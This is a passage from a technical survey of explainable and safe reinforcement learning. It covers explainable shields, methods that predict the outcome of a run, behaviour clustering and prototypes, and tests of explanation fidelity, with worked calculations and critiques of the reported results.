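Davoodi and Komeili write that they "refrain from claiming success" because they had no robust way to check the result. Testing the explanations properly would require real-world experiments, which health and ethical concerns may rule out.

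### A shield that explains what it blocks

When the designer knows how likely each move is, a shield can block actions that are too likely to end in failure. An ordinary shield stores the permitted actions for each state in a large table, without the reasons for them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) turns this table into small decision trees.

They define the risk of a state as $F_h^{\min}(s)$, the failure probability under the safest policy. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

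$$R_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,F_{h-1}^{\min}(s').$$

A state in which the failure has already happened has a risk of 1. The designer chooses a threshold $\theta$, and an action is safe if its risk is no higher than $\theta$. Every state then falls into one of four categories:

- **safe**, if all its actions are safe;
- **critical**, if some actions are safe and others are not;
- **dangerous**, if no action is safe but no failure has happened yet;
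- **unsafe**, if the failure has happened.

The shield allows every action in a safe state and only the safe actions in a critical one. In a dangerous state it allows only the least risky action.

The explanation has three levels. A tree built in advance sorts states into the four categories. While the agent is running, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current state's group. If the user asks why the shield blocks a particular action, the program draws an *execution tree* of the most likely ways that action leads to failure even if the agent takes the safest action at every later step.

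In one example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is safe when the gap is under 5 metres. The execution tree shows the car keeping its speed and reaching position 5, after which it hits the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

These trees don't make the copying errors that a student policy makes. Rieder and colleagues grow the first tree until it puts every state in the same category as the shield does. Whether those categories are correct depends on the probabilities in the designer's model of the environment. The trees also explain only what the shield forbids, not how the neural network chooses among the permitted actions.

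### The edge of a roof

Suppose an inspection robot is in cell B at the edge of a flat roof. If it goes "along" the edge, it falls with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays in B. If it goes "away" from the edge, it falls with probability 0.01 and otherwise reaches cell A, where staying put is safe. The designer wants to know how likely the robot is to fall within three steps.

The calculation works backwards. With one step left in B, the safest choice is "away", with a risk of 0.01. With two steps left, "away" is still the safest choice and the risk is still 0.01, because the robot can stay in A afterwards. The three-step risks of the two actions are therefore

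$$R_3(B,\text{along}) = 0.05 + 0.95\times 0.01 = 0.0595,$$

$$R_3(B,\text{away}) = 0.01 + 0.99\times 0 = 0.01.$$

The category of B depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Is "along" safe? | Is "away" safe? | Category of B | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | yes | yes | safe | both |
| 0.03 | no | yes | critical | away |
| 0.005 | no | no | dangerous | away |

Lowering the threshold from 0.03 to 0.005 changes the label from critical to dangerous, but the robot is no closer to falling and the shield allows the same action. Someone who sees the label without knowing the threshold would learn little from it.

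An agent that always goes along the edge falls within three steps with probability

$$1-0.95^3 \approx 0.143.$$

This is more than twice the reported risk of 0.0595, because the shield's calculation assumes that the robot goes along once and then takes the safest way out. With a threshold of 0.03, the difference has no practical effect, since the shield forces the robot away from the edge. But with a threshold of 0.06, B counts as safe and the shield lets the robot go along repeatedly, which gives it a 79% chance of falling over 30 steps. Heck and colleagues warn about judging each step separately because small permitted risks accumulate in this way.

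The execution tree can also understate the total risk, because its program collects the most likely routes to failure only until their combined probability passes the threshold. At a threshold of 0.03, the immediate fall alone exceeds it, so the user sees a 5% chance of falling after "along" instead of the full 5.95%. The lower figure is still enough to justify blocking the action.

### Ice, traffic and the model of the world

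Rieder and colleagues tested the trees in Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery tiles with holes. Each move had a 5% chance of sending the agent in another direction, and the shield blocked actions with more than a 7.5% chance of an eventual fall. In one position, the execution tree showed that moving north had an 8% chance of leading to a hole, just over the limit.

The experiments used ten randomly generated lakes of each size, from 5×5 to 50×50 tiles. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table, but their size depended heavily on the number of holes. When about 4% of the tiles were holes, the trees stayed small even on large lakes. They grew when the share was 20%, because holes close together made it harder to separate critical from dangerous positions.

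The trees also relied on features that people had supplied, such as the distance to the nearest hole in each direction. With coordinates alone, a tree would have to describe the area around each hole separately.

On a simulated highway, the agent had to reach the end of the road without colliding with other vehicles. The shield enforced a gap of 20 metres and allowed no risk at all. Rieder and colleagues compared the sizes of the table, one tree for the whole shield, and the trees in the two levels:

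| Highway | Table entries | Nodes in one tree | Nodes in first-level tree | Nodes in second-level trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speeds | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, agent changes speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speeds | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, agent changes speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

For the hardest version, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, with just under 70 nodes in the first-level tree and an average of 36 in the second-level trees. By either count, a user who reads the first-level tree and one second-level tree sees a little over 100 nodes.

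Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. One tree for the whole shield is about 420 times smaller than the table, and the two levels reduce what the user reads by another factor of about five. With fixed speeds, the two levels give no further reduction. A user who wants the reason for one decision could also follow a single path through the 555-node tree. The two levels are more useful for seeing the general pattern, such as when changing lanes becomes dangerous.

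An average tree size can also hide one unwieldy tree. In the two-lane version where the agent changes speed, one second-level tree had 81 nodes and the rest were small. Rieder and colleagues found that a feature designed for the special cases would drastically shrink the largest highway tree. Finding such features takes detailed knowledge of the task, so they plan to automate the search.

The highway test also showed that the shield's reliability depends on the model of the environment. Although the shield's threshold was zero, the agent crashed a few times while training on the hardest version, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to small errors in their model. The trees would classify the state before such a crash as the shield did, so they would also misjudge the danger.

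Any shield of this kind already needs such a model, so explaining the shield requires no extra information. But a designer who has only a log can't use the method without first estimating the probabilities from that log. Davoodi and Komeili's graph is a cruder substitute for that situation.

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in the trees and left a user study for later work. Smaller trees are probably easier to understand, but no one has tested whether people who read them can predict what the shield will block. The researchers also plan to focus the explanations on states the trained agent visits often, because it rarely visits the whole state space.

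### Predicting the result of a finished run

A designer without a model of the environment or a list of fatal states may still know how each run ended. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses these outcomes to train a model that predicts an agent's final reward from the states and actions of a whole run, and shows which time steps the prediction depends on most. The model needs no access to the agent's network.

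Guo and colleagues first considered two simpler designs. One trains an ordinary neural network to predict the reward and then explains it with a saliency method, but this post hoc explanation adds its own errors. The other puts an *attention* layer at the input, which weights each time step before a later network makes the prediction, but the weights may not reflect how that network uses the steps. The researchers therefore put the readable part at the end of the model.

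The model begins with a recurrent neural network, which reads the run in order and produces a list of numbers $h_t$ for each step. A small network turns the last of these into a list $e$ that represents the whole run. A *Gaussian process* then assigns each step a hidden value. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a *kernel* determines how closely the values at two points should agree. For two steps from different runs, the kernel in EDGE has the form

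$$k = \alpha_t^2\, e^{-d(h,h')^2/2} + \alpha_e^2\, e^{-d(e,e')^2/2},$$

where $d$ is a distance with learned scales. The first term is large when the two steps are similar, and the second when the two runs are similar as a whole. The learned numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_e$ set the balance between them. In Pong, two moments when the paddle meets the ball could get similar hidden values even if they come from different games.

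Finally, the model predicts the reward as a weighted sum of the hidden values:

$$\hat y = \sum_t w_t f_t.$$

If a run has three steps with hidden values of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3 and the weights are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.4, the prediction is $0.05 - 2.4 + 0.12 = -2.23$. The second step accounts for almost all of it. For results such as a win or a loss, the model has a separate set of weights for each.

An exact calculation would compare every recorded step with every other, which is too slow for large data sets. Guo and colleagues instead use a limited number of learned reference points, called *inducing points*, to represent the full record.

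Saulières classes EDGE as self-explainable, but only its final sum fits that description. The hidden values come from a recurrent network and a Gaussian process, and are as hard to interpret as an encoder's output. The basic version also uses the same weight for a given time step in every run, which can work when games start alike and follow a similar course. But the vacuum cleaner might reach the stairs after two minutes in one run and after ten in another. For individual runs, Guo and colleagues suggest looking for steps that are highly correlated with the important ones, or using a small network to calculate new weights for each run.

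### Do the highlighted steps matter?

To test an explanation, Guo and colleagues replayed a recorded game up to the longest unbroken stretch among its most important steps. They replaced the agent's actions in that stretch with random ones, let the agent finish the game, and measured how much the final reward changed. With $p_l$ for the stretch's share of the game and $p_d$ for the change as a share of the largest possible change, the score is

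$$\log p_l - \log p_d.$$

Lower scores are better. If disrupting a stretch that covers 5% of a game causes half the maximum change, the score is $\log 0.05 - \log 0.5 = -2.3$. If disrupting it causes only 5% of the maximum change, the score is 0. EDGE had the best scores in Pong and in two simulated contests between humanoid figures, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. The methods it was compared with included saliency methods and networks with attention.

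They then used the explanations to make agents lose. They found the 30 time steps that were most often important across 2,000 winning games, and forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points with the steps from EDGE and by 30 with those from the best alternative. In the other two games, it fell by 35 and 43 points with EDGE's steps, only about one or two points more than with the best alternative, which is a small difference compared with the variation between repeated experiments.

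Repairing an agent was harder. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at the important steps and stored any actions that turned a loss into a win. Adding these actions to the policy raised its win rate by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

The explanations gave much better results in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. Another research group had trained the blocker to confuse the runner by falling over on purpose. EDGE linked the runner's losses to the moments when the blocker fell. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those moments, the runner's win rate rose by 35 points, compared with 25 for the best alternative.

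These results are good evidence that EDGE finds steps where the agent's actions matter, at least in these games. Whether it finds the original mistake is less clear. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the paddle missed the ball. Guo and colleagues infer that the agent lost because it was out of position, but it must have moved out of position earlier. The miss predicts the result very well because the result is almost certain by then. The recurrent network makes the original mistake harder to locate, since its numbers for one step also contain information from the steps before it.

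EDGE also can't warn an operator in time to stop a failure, because it needs the complete run before it can make a prediction. A developer can still use it to investigate the failure afterwards.

### What followed EDGE

Researchers continued to study Guo and colleagues' question but soon moved away from the Gaussian process. Yu, Guo and colleagues designed *AIRS* (2023) for agents in computer security. It uses a neural network to estimate how much each step of a particular run contributed to the final reward. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts the return from video, then hides parts of the run to find which states the prediction depends on.

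All of these methods learn from a fixed collection of runs. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the methods' accuracy depends on the quality of that collection, and that the methods have limited ability to judge states it does not contain. This is a serious limitation for predicting failure, because the collection may include very few failures if the agent is well trained.

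Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on EDGE, tried intervention instead of prediction in *StateMask*. They criticised EDGE for errors in its reward predictions and difficulty with long runs. They also wrote that EDGE needs a separate model for each new run. This is hard to reconcile with the basic version of EDGE, because Guo and colleagues applied its single set of weights to games it had not seen.

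StateMask trains a second network, the *mask*, which determines at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The mask is trained to keep the average return as close as possible to the original while replacing a minimum share of actions, since otherwise it could replace none. The important steps are those where the mask rarely replaces the action. In Pong, it can let the paddle move randomly while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

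This requires an environment where the agent can play many more games, and a way to get the agent's action in each state. Cheng and colleagues report much higher fidelity than earlier methods on ten tasks, including StarCraft II and the board game Connect 4. *RICE* (2024) simplified the training and reports similar fidelity with less computation. It then uses the important steps to train the agent further, which improves the agent more than StateMask's own repair method does.

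StateMask's importance score, like other measures of importance, is not a failure probability. It is low once the ball is out of reach, even though the agent will miss it. Matching the average return can also hide games that the agent lost because of the mask. If the agent wins 50 of 100 games and the masked agent wins only the other 50, the averages are equal even though the mask changed every result.

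Random actions are also unlike the small errors that a robot makes in practice. For policies trained to imitate demonstrations, *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead scores each demonstrated state by how critical a small deviation from the expert's action would be there. To compute the scores, it trains an adversary that can change each part of the policy's action only by a small fixed amount, and a network that estimates the resulting values. A robot arm should get a low score when carrying a cup through open space and a high score when lowering it onto a narrow shelf. The scores then determine how often each demonstrated state appears in training.

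## Showing behaviour that unfolds over many steps

A failure probability or an importance score describes one moment, but much of what an agent does takes many steps. To turn round in a narrow corridor, the vacuum cleaner drives forward to the left, reverses to the right and drives forward again. A prototype could correctly show that the vacuum cleaner reverses because a wall is close, but the owner would still not know that it was turning round. BET's Bones had the same limitation with the "hit and run" tactic in StarCraft II.

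### Typical behaviour and critical moments

A summary can show what an agent usually does or where its choices matter most, and these are rarely the same. Suppose a cleaning robot's outing lasts 1,500 steps. The robot spends 1,400 of them cleaning in straight lanes and 30 docking, and once in 50 outings it spends two steps at the top of the stairs. A few random clips would almost certainly miss the stairs, but clips of the most important states might show nothing else. Whether docking is typical depends on how it is counted, because it takes only 2% of the robot's time but happens in every outing.

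*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes a program that summarises an agent by its critical moments. The program runs 50 simulations and keeps five clips of the states with the largest gaps in action value. Each clip contains the 29 states before the critical state, the state itself and the ten states after it.

After picking a state, the program skips the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap. This can make it miss the peak of an event. For example, if it picks the moment when a ghost starts to close in on Pac-Man, and the decisive turn comes 20 steps later, the clip ends too early to show it. The most important states may also all be similar. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary, so a less important event of a different kind can stay in the summary.

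Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of two Pac-Man agents and asked which should play on their behalf. People picked the better agent more often from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones, and far more often than from the first few clips of play. In a second test with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped people choose better between the two agents closest in skill. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy.

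Random clips mostly show typical behaviour, because frequent states are more likely to appear in them. The first test therefore suggests that critical moments are better than typical behaviour for judging skill. The test did not cover what the agents usually do, and five clips of narrow escapes would be a poor guide to that. Amir and Amir write that a summary should also convey how likely its states are, so that people don't give single events too much or too little weight.

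*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that clips of critical moments can also mislead viewers about skill, because two agents of very different ability can produce similar clips if they act alike in the most important states. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) adds criteria for selecting states beyond the gap in action values, and lets people view sequences of relevant states.

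### Prototypes that last for a whole manoeuvre

Dobravec and Žabkar (2026), in *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*, extend PW-Net from stored states to stored stretches of behaviour. Starting from a trained PPO network, their program

1. runs the network and records its encoder's output and its action at every step;
2. cuts the runs into overlapping windows of $L$ steps;
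3. turns each window into one list of numbers and groups the lists with k-means;
4. keeps the real window nearest each cluster's centre as a prototype;
5. trains a new policy to reproduce the network's action by comparing the latest $L$ steps with the prototypes.

Each cluster is a *scenario*, such as driving straight or taking a corner. The new policy calculates its actions as PW-Net does, but compares whole windows. Each prototype is a real window, so it shows something that happened, which an averaged Bone may not.

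In Car Racing, Dobravec and Žabkar used windows of 100 steps and two scenarios. One prototype shows a left turn and the other shows driving forward. The squared errors over a window's 100 steps and three controls add up to 2.418, so the root-mean-square error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.418}{100\times 3}} \approx 0.09.$$

This error is 4.5% of the steering range and 9% of the range for acceleration or braking. The match is close on average, but a single error of 0.9 among a hundred otherwise perfect control values would give the same figure. Having only two prototypes also limits the explanation. In a right-hand bend, it can only show how closely the last 100 steps resemble a left turn or straight driving.

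The other task was to control voltage in a model of a real low-voltage electricity network in Slovenia. Seven customers have solar panels and batteries, and every 15 minutes the agent adjusts their output or consumption to keep voltages within 5% of the nominal value. Dobravec and Žabkar used windows of 96 steps, which is one day, and three scenarios: low load with voltages near nominal, ordinary daytime variation, and strong sunshine with high voltages. They report these rewards over 20 episodes:

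| Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 221.80 | 12.60 | 201.00 | 257.50 |
| PW-Net | 220.67 | 17.89 | 185.80 | 249.50 |
| Temporal prototypes | 211.47 | 14.60 | 168.40 | 231.80 |

The temporal prototypes lowered the mean reward by about 5%. If the episodes are independent, the 95% range for the drop is roughly 2 to 19 points, so the drop is probably real. The lowest episode reward was 16% below the network's lowest, although a minimum over 20 episodes is very uncertain.

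The day-long window makes explanations less reliable early in the day. Each run also lasts one day, so by nine in the morning only 36 of the 96 steps have happened. The program fills the other 60 places with padding and compares the result with prototypes that cover a whole day, so a strong match to the sunny-day prototype at that hour is weak evidence that the day will be sunny.

Experts at the network's operator found that the explanations matched their understanding of the network. This is encouraging, but Dobravec works for the operator, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

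Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that their method does not select rare but critical states as prototypes. Each prototype is the real window nearest a cluster's centre, so if a cluster contains 10,000 ordinary windows and ten near-collisions, the prototype will show typical behaviour. They suggest adding rare dangerous events as prototypes explicitly, or using other safeguards, such as asking a person to approve actions when similarity is low.

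### Graphs and trees of behaviour

Prototypes show what each manoeuvre looks like but not which one tends to come next. Topin and Veloso show how behaviour tends to unfold with an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats similarly, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another under the agent's policy.

Predicting several moves ahead from the graph requires assuming that the next group depends only on the present one. The predictions can then be wrong even when every probability in the graph is correct. Suppose the vacuum cleaner always drives from the dock through the hallway to the bedroom and returns the same way. Half of its exits from the hallway lead to the bedroom and half to the dock, so the graph gives each a probability of 0.5. It then predicts that half of all outings will turn back in the hallway, which never happens.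 It also gives the actual route, from the dock to the bedroom and straight back, a probability of $0.5\times 0.5 = 0.25$. Splitting the hallway into an outward and a homeward node would correct both predictions.

How the method groups states therefore matters a great deal. An ordinary decision tree groups them by action alone, so it could put a robot driving forward at 80% charge together with one driving forward at 5%. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, group states by three things at once: the agent's action, the return that followed, and the change in the state at the next step. Their program scores a possible question by

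$$Q^{*} = \theta_A\frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V\frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D\frac{Q_D}{I_D}.$$

Here $Q_A$, $Q_V$ and $Q_D$ measure how much the question reduces the variation in actions, returns and state changes within the groups. $I_A$, $I_V$ and $I_D$ measure that variation before any split. The designer chooses the weights $\theta$.

Suppose a question about battery charge reduces the three kinds of variation by 10%, 60% and 5% of their original levels, and a question about dirt reduces them by 40%, 5% and 15%. A tree that considers only actions would use the dirt question, which scores 0.40 against 0.10 for the battery question. With equal weights, the battery question scores higher, 0.25 against 0.20, because battery charge predicts much better how the run will turn out.

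Each leaf stores the predicted action, the average return and the average state change. It also stores the probability of moving to each other leaf and the average time before the move. Bewley and Lawry count each visit to a leaf once, however long it lasts, so a slow manoeuvre doesn't count many times.

One test used a high-scoring agent for a simulated moon landing, with 100,000 recorded steps and a tree with 450 leaves. Although the task is symmetrical, the agent received more reward when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider path, and sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground into position. It corrected leftward tilts directly but overshot when correcting rightward ones. These faults appear only over a whole approach, so a list of the agent's actions would not have revealed them.

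However, few people could find them by reading 450 leaves. Bewley and Lawry used plots and simulated paths instead. Their program builds each path by finding the most probable sequence of leaves between two states. Such a path may never have occurred in the records, and it relies on the assumption that failed in the hallway, so a developer should look for a similar recorded run before believing it.

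A *behaviour tree* is a control structure, common in games and robotics, in which an action can continue until some condition ends it. Wan, Liu and colleagues fit one to a trained agent in *Unraveling Explainable Reinforcement Learning Using Behavior Tree Structures*. Their method, XRLBT, uses k-means to group states by how the features change from one step to the next. It turns the boundaries of each group into conditions, combines these into trees, and tests the trees for performance and size.

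In the Atari game Bowling, one branch starts moving the ball down once it is more than 10 pixels off the centre line, and keeps moving it down until it has crossed the line. So when the ball is five pixels off, the correct action depends on whether the branch has already started moving the ball down. A decision tree that uses only the ball's current position can't express that rule.

Wan and colleagues report that their trees outperformed other tree-based explanations in six environments. But grouping states by how they change can merge behaviours with different purposes. For example, the vacuum cleaner's position changes in the same way whether it drives forward to clean or to reach the dock.

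### Putting risk on the behaviour graph

Shefin and colleagues take the behaviour graph in xSRL from CAPS, their earlier method, and print their estimates of reward and cost on it. A user supplies statements that can be true or false of a state, such as "near an obstacle". CAPS then groups up to 500 recorded steps, choosing groups that predict the agent's moves well and are easy to read, and labels each group with the user's statements.

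For each group $B$, xSRL then averages the cost estimates of its $n$ states:

$$Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in B}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\mathrm{risk}}(s,a)\bigr].$$

It averages the estimated future reward in the same way. If the agent has a separate safety policy that can take over from its task policy, the graph also marks each action as a task or safety decision, depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group.

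Averaging can hide the states that matter most in a safety graph. If 98 of a group's states have an estimated cost of 0.01 and two have 0.9, the group's average is about 0.03. A designer could print the highest value or the average of the worst 5% next to the group's average.

The graphs did not describe the agents very accurately. When Shefin and colleagues tested them in a navigation task with obstacles, the graph correctly predicted the agent's action in 63% of steps, but in only 32% to 34% for three agents with added safety training or a safety policy. Shefin and colleagues write in their introduction that the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5%, but in their results it ranges from 33.2% to 62.8% across the agents.

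The explanations were tested on 270 people, in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of the three protected agents with one of three explanations: the reward and risk estimates at the riskiest moments, the CAPS graph, or the full xSRL graph. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They answered these questions for the agent under attack, both with and without its protection, and then chose which of the two was safer.

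| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | People who chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL, graph and estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the three groups for each explanation. The results support the graph more than the combination of the two explanations, which Shefin and colleagues conclude worked best. Ninety people answered three questions each, so the lead of 3.7 points for protected agents comes to ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The risk estimates made no difference for unprotected agents, and slightly fewer people chose the safer agent when shown them.

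The risk estimates may be more useful to developers. Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find high-risk groups of states, then attacked an agent by making it take harmful actions there. Attacking half of the states in those groups reduced the agent's safety by about 72%, which shows that the agent is vulnerable there. To show that these groups contain the agent's most vulnerable states, they would also have to attack the same number of other states and compare the damage.

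### Finding behaviours in the records or building them in

The methods so far search for groups after the agent has finished training. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) do this in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* using a log of states and actions, without rewards or access to the agent.

The program trains a network to read the log in order and predict the states that follow. At each step, the network has to summarise what has happened so far using one of a limited set of learned codes, which work like a vocabulary of short behaviours. The program then links the codes in a graph, cuts the graph where the links are weak, and treats each piece as a behaviour. In the game Seaquest, the behaviours included moving left, refilling oxygen and firing repeatedly from one spot.

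The strength of the link between codes $c_i$ and $c_j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Count}(c_i\to c_j) + \lambda\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2,$$

where the count is the normalised frequency of moves from one to the other. Rishav and colleagues intend the second term to keep similar codes together, but as printed it does the opposite. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and a frequency of 0.1, two codes at a squared distance of 0.04 get a link of 0.116, while two codes at a squared distance of 4 get 1.7. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check the released code, because a term that falls with distance would fit the stated aim.

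To explain a new action, the program trains a separate imitator on each behaviour and finds the one whose prediction is closest to that action. This can fail when behaviours share actions. For example, cleaning and docking both involve driving forward, so their imitators might give "forward" probabilities of 88% and 85%. A difference of three percentage points would then decide which behaviour the owner sees.

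In the journal version, which appeared in September 2025, Rishav and colleagues report testing the method in four environments. They found that it did better than explanations based on whole trajectories on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, instead build the groups into the agent. They add a module to a PPO network and train it together with the policy. The module compresses the network's description of each state to a point in two dimensions, and is trained to keep similar states close together. It then assigns the point to one of eight clusters, and the policy receives the cluster's number as an extra input.

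Zhang and colleagues report that their method achieved almost the same game scores as ordinary PPO. In Ninja, where the player jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right, the clusters corresponded to actions such as making a high jump or walking to the right-hand edge. In one episode, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge with a wall to the right and no mushroom in view, yet its state stayed in the cluster for approaching the mushroom. The cluster label helped to expose the agent's mistake, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the agent relied on the wall to recognise the end of the level.

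Fifteen people also rated clips from the clusters. Their average agreement that each cluster showed one consistent skill was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Comparing these ratings with ratings of randomly grouped clips would show how much of this agreement came from the clustering.

Building the groups into the agent makes them part of its decisions, but it also changes the agent. Zhang and colleagues ask whether agents naturally group states by meaning, but training with the module makes the clusters tighter, and their map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters. The results therefore describe agents with the module. A developer who has to explain an existing agent needs a method that works from its records.

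| Method | What it groups | When it finds the groups | Do the groups affect the agent's actions? | Does it report risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal prototypes | Windows of many steps | After training | Only if the new policy replaces the network | No |
| Abstract policy graph | States | After training | No | No |
| TripleTree | States | After training | No | Average return in each leaf |
| XRLBT | States, by how they change | After training | Only if the tree replaces the network | No |
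| xSRL | States | After training | No | Estimated future cost |
| Behaviour discovery | Steps and what came before them | After training, from a log | No | No |
| Semantic clustering | States | During training | Yes | No |

### Choosing the window and the number of clusters

The window should be about as long as the manoeuvre the designer wants to show. Dobravec and Žabkar chose 100 steps in Car Racing to cover a bend and the straights around it. For the voltage task they chose one day, because demand and sunshine follow a daily cycle. Rishav and colleagues gave their network sequences of up to 50 or 60 steps, depending on the task.

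If docking takes the vacuum cleaner 30 steps, a ten-step window cuts it into pieces, and the program may report approaching, lining up and driving in as three behaviours. The designer can recognise this because the same clusters nearly always follow one another in the same order. In a 200-step window, docking takes up only 15% of the time, so the cleaning beforehand largely determines which cluster the window is assigned to. The clips will then contain two or three manoeuvres, and the actions will vary widely when a cluster's windows are plotted together.

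Even a window of the right length can start at the wrong moment. If 0 means driving straight and 1 means turning, the sequences 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 show the same manoeuvre, with the turn starting one step earlier in the second. A step-by-step comparison finds a difference at the second step. *Dynamic time warping* can stretch one sequence to fit the other, so it finds no difference here. Dobravec and Žabkar use it to choose the number of clusters but form the clusters with ordinary k-means, so the clustering can still separate windows that differ only in timing.

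They tried two to eight clusters and chose the smallest number at which the windows in each cluster became clearly more alike, the clusters stayed stable when the program started from different points, and people could tell the clusters apart. The first criterion is a form of the elbow rule, which Schubert found unreliable, so the other two should count for more.

Rishav and colleagues estimate the number of behaviours from the eigenvalues of the code graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix that records how strongly the codes are linked. If the graph consisted of three separate pieces, three eigenvalues would be zero, and weak links between the pieces would raise them only slightly. If the smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.61, the jump after the third therefore suggests three behaviours. However, the eigenvalues depend on $\lambda$, which Rishav and colleagues adjusted until people could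 interpret the clusters. The clusters are interpretable partly because of this tuning, so their interpretability is weaker evidence that the agent really has those behaviours.

With too few clusters, some clusters combine different behaviours. Zhang and colleagues found this with eight clusters in Ninja, where one cluster covered both walking to the first platform and crossing it to jump to the next. Averaging the windows in a cluster can hide the problem, because equal left and right turns cancel out and look like straight driving. The designer should therefore plot individual windows as well as the average.

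Several clusters with the same name suggest that there are too many clusters. In Rishav and colleagues' simple grid world, five of the 12 clusters were forms of exploration and two were transitions. They attribute the repeated exploration to the data, which came from partly trained agents that still explored a great deal, but the program may also have split one behaviour into several clusters. Labels that switch back and forth within a single manoeuvre also suggest too many clusters.

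Dobravec and Žabkar also check that each prototype has close neighbours, to show that it represents frequent behaviour. Overlapping windows make this test too easy to pass. If each window starts one step after the previous one, a 100-step window shares 99 steps with the next, so even a unique accident would have 25 close neighbours from the same run. The designer should count only neighbours from other runs.

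## Checking the explanation before relying on it

Any of these models can produce an explanation that sounds right but is wrong, so the designer has to test the explanations on runs that weren't used to build the model or choose its settings. It makes sense to start with automated tests, because a model that fails those isn't worth showing to people.

### Does the student act like its teacher?

Fidelity on the teacher's recorded states is the easiest thing to measure, but it means little without a baseline. If the vacuum cleaner drives forward in 90% of states, a student that always answers "forward" has 90% fidelity and explains nothing. A student with 95.9% fidelity removes

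$$\frac{95.9-90}{100-90} = 59\%$$

of the errors that the constant answer makes. In Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, Qian and colleagues found that one of their teachers, trained with A2C, took a single action throughout. Copying it was trivial, so they draw no conclusions from those results.

The highest achievable fidelity can also be below 100%. If the teacher chooses at random between two equally good routes, it repeats its own choice only half the time, so no student can be expected to match it more often there. The designer can estimate this limit by sampling the teacher's action twice in the same state and comparing the two.

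It also helps to calculate fidelity separately for each action. If docking takes up 2% of the vacuum cleaner's time, a student that gets every docking decision wrong loses only two percentage points of overall fidelity.

The next test is to let the student act and compare its choice at each state with the one the teacher would have made. Errors compound when a student runs by itself, so fidelity may drop from 96% on the teacher's states to, say, 80% on the student's own. Such a drop means the student reaches states that the records don't cover. The drop matters if the student will take control, or if someone uses it to forecast the agent's behaviour several moves ahead. For a student that only comments on the teacher's decisions, new runs of the teacher are a better test. A designer who has only a log can't test the student on its own states and shouldn't rely on its forecasts.

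Full runs show whether the remaining disagreements between the student and the teacher matter. Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, because in their moon-landing task the student with higher fidelity earned far less reward. The designer should start the teacher and the student from the same positions with the same random seeds, and compare them run by run. This removes much of the effect of lucky starts and reveals pairs of runs that ended differently even though the averages agree.

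If the student is supposed to describe the teacher, a large gap between their returns in either direction counts against the student. A higher return is welcome if the student will replace the teacher. Failures should be counted separately, because a few crashes may hardly change the average return. Even if no failure occurs in $n$ independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, which is 1.5% for 200 runs.

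### Does the risk score predict what it claims?

Suppose a designer has fitted a student to the delivery robot and wants to test the student's risk score on 1,000 held-out states. For each state, the designer records the score, whether the student and teacher chose different actions, and whether the teacher had a collision within the next 20 steps. The designer set the limits of the three risk bands before counting anything. The brackets give 95% ranges for the true rates.

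| Risk band | States | Disagreements with the teacher | Collisions within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 6, or 1% (0.5–2.2%) | 12, or 2% (1.1–3.5%) |
| Middle | 300 | 15, or 5% (3.1–8.1%) | 6, or 2% (0.9–4.3%) |
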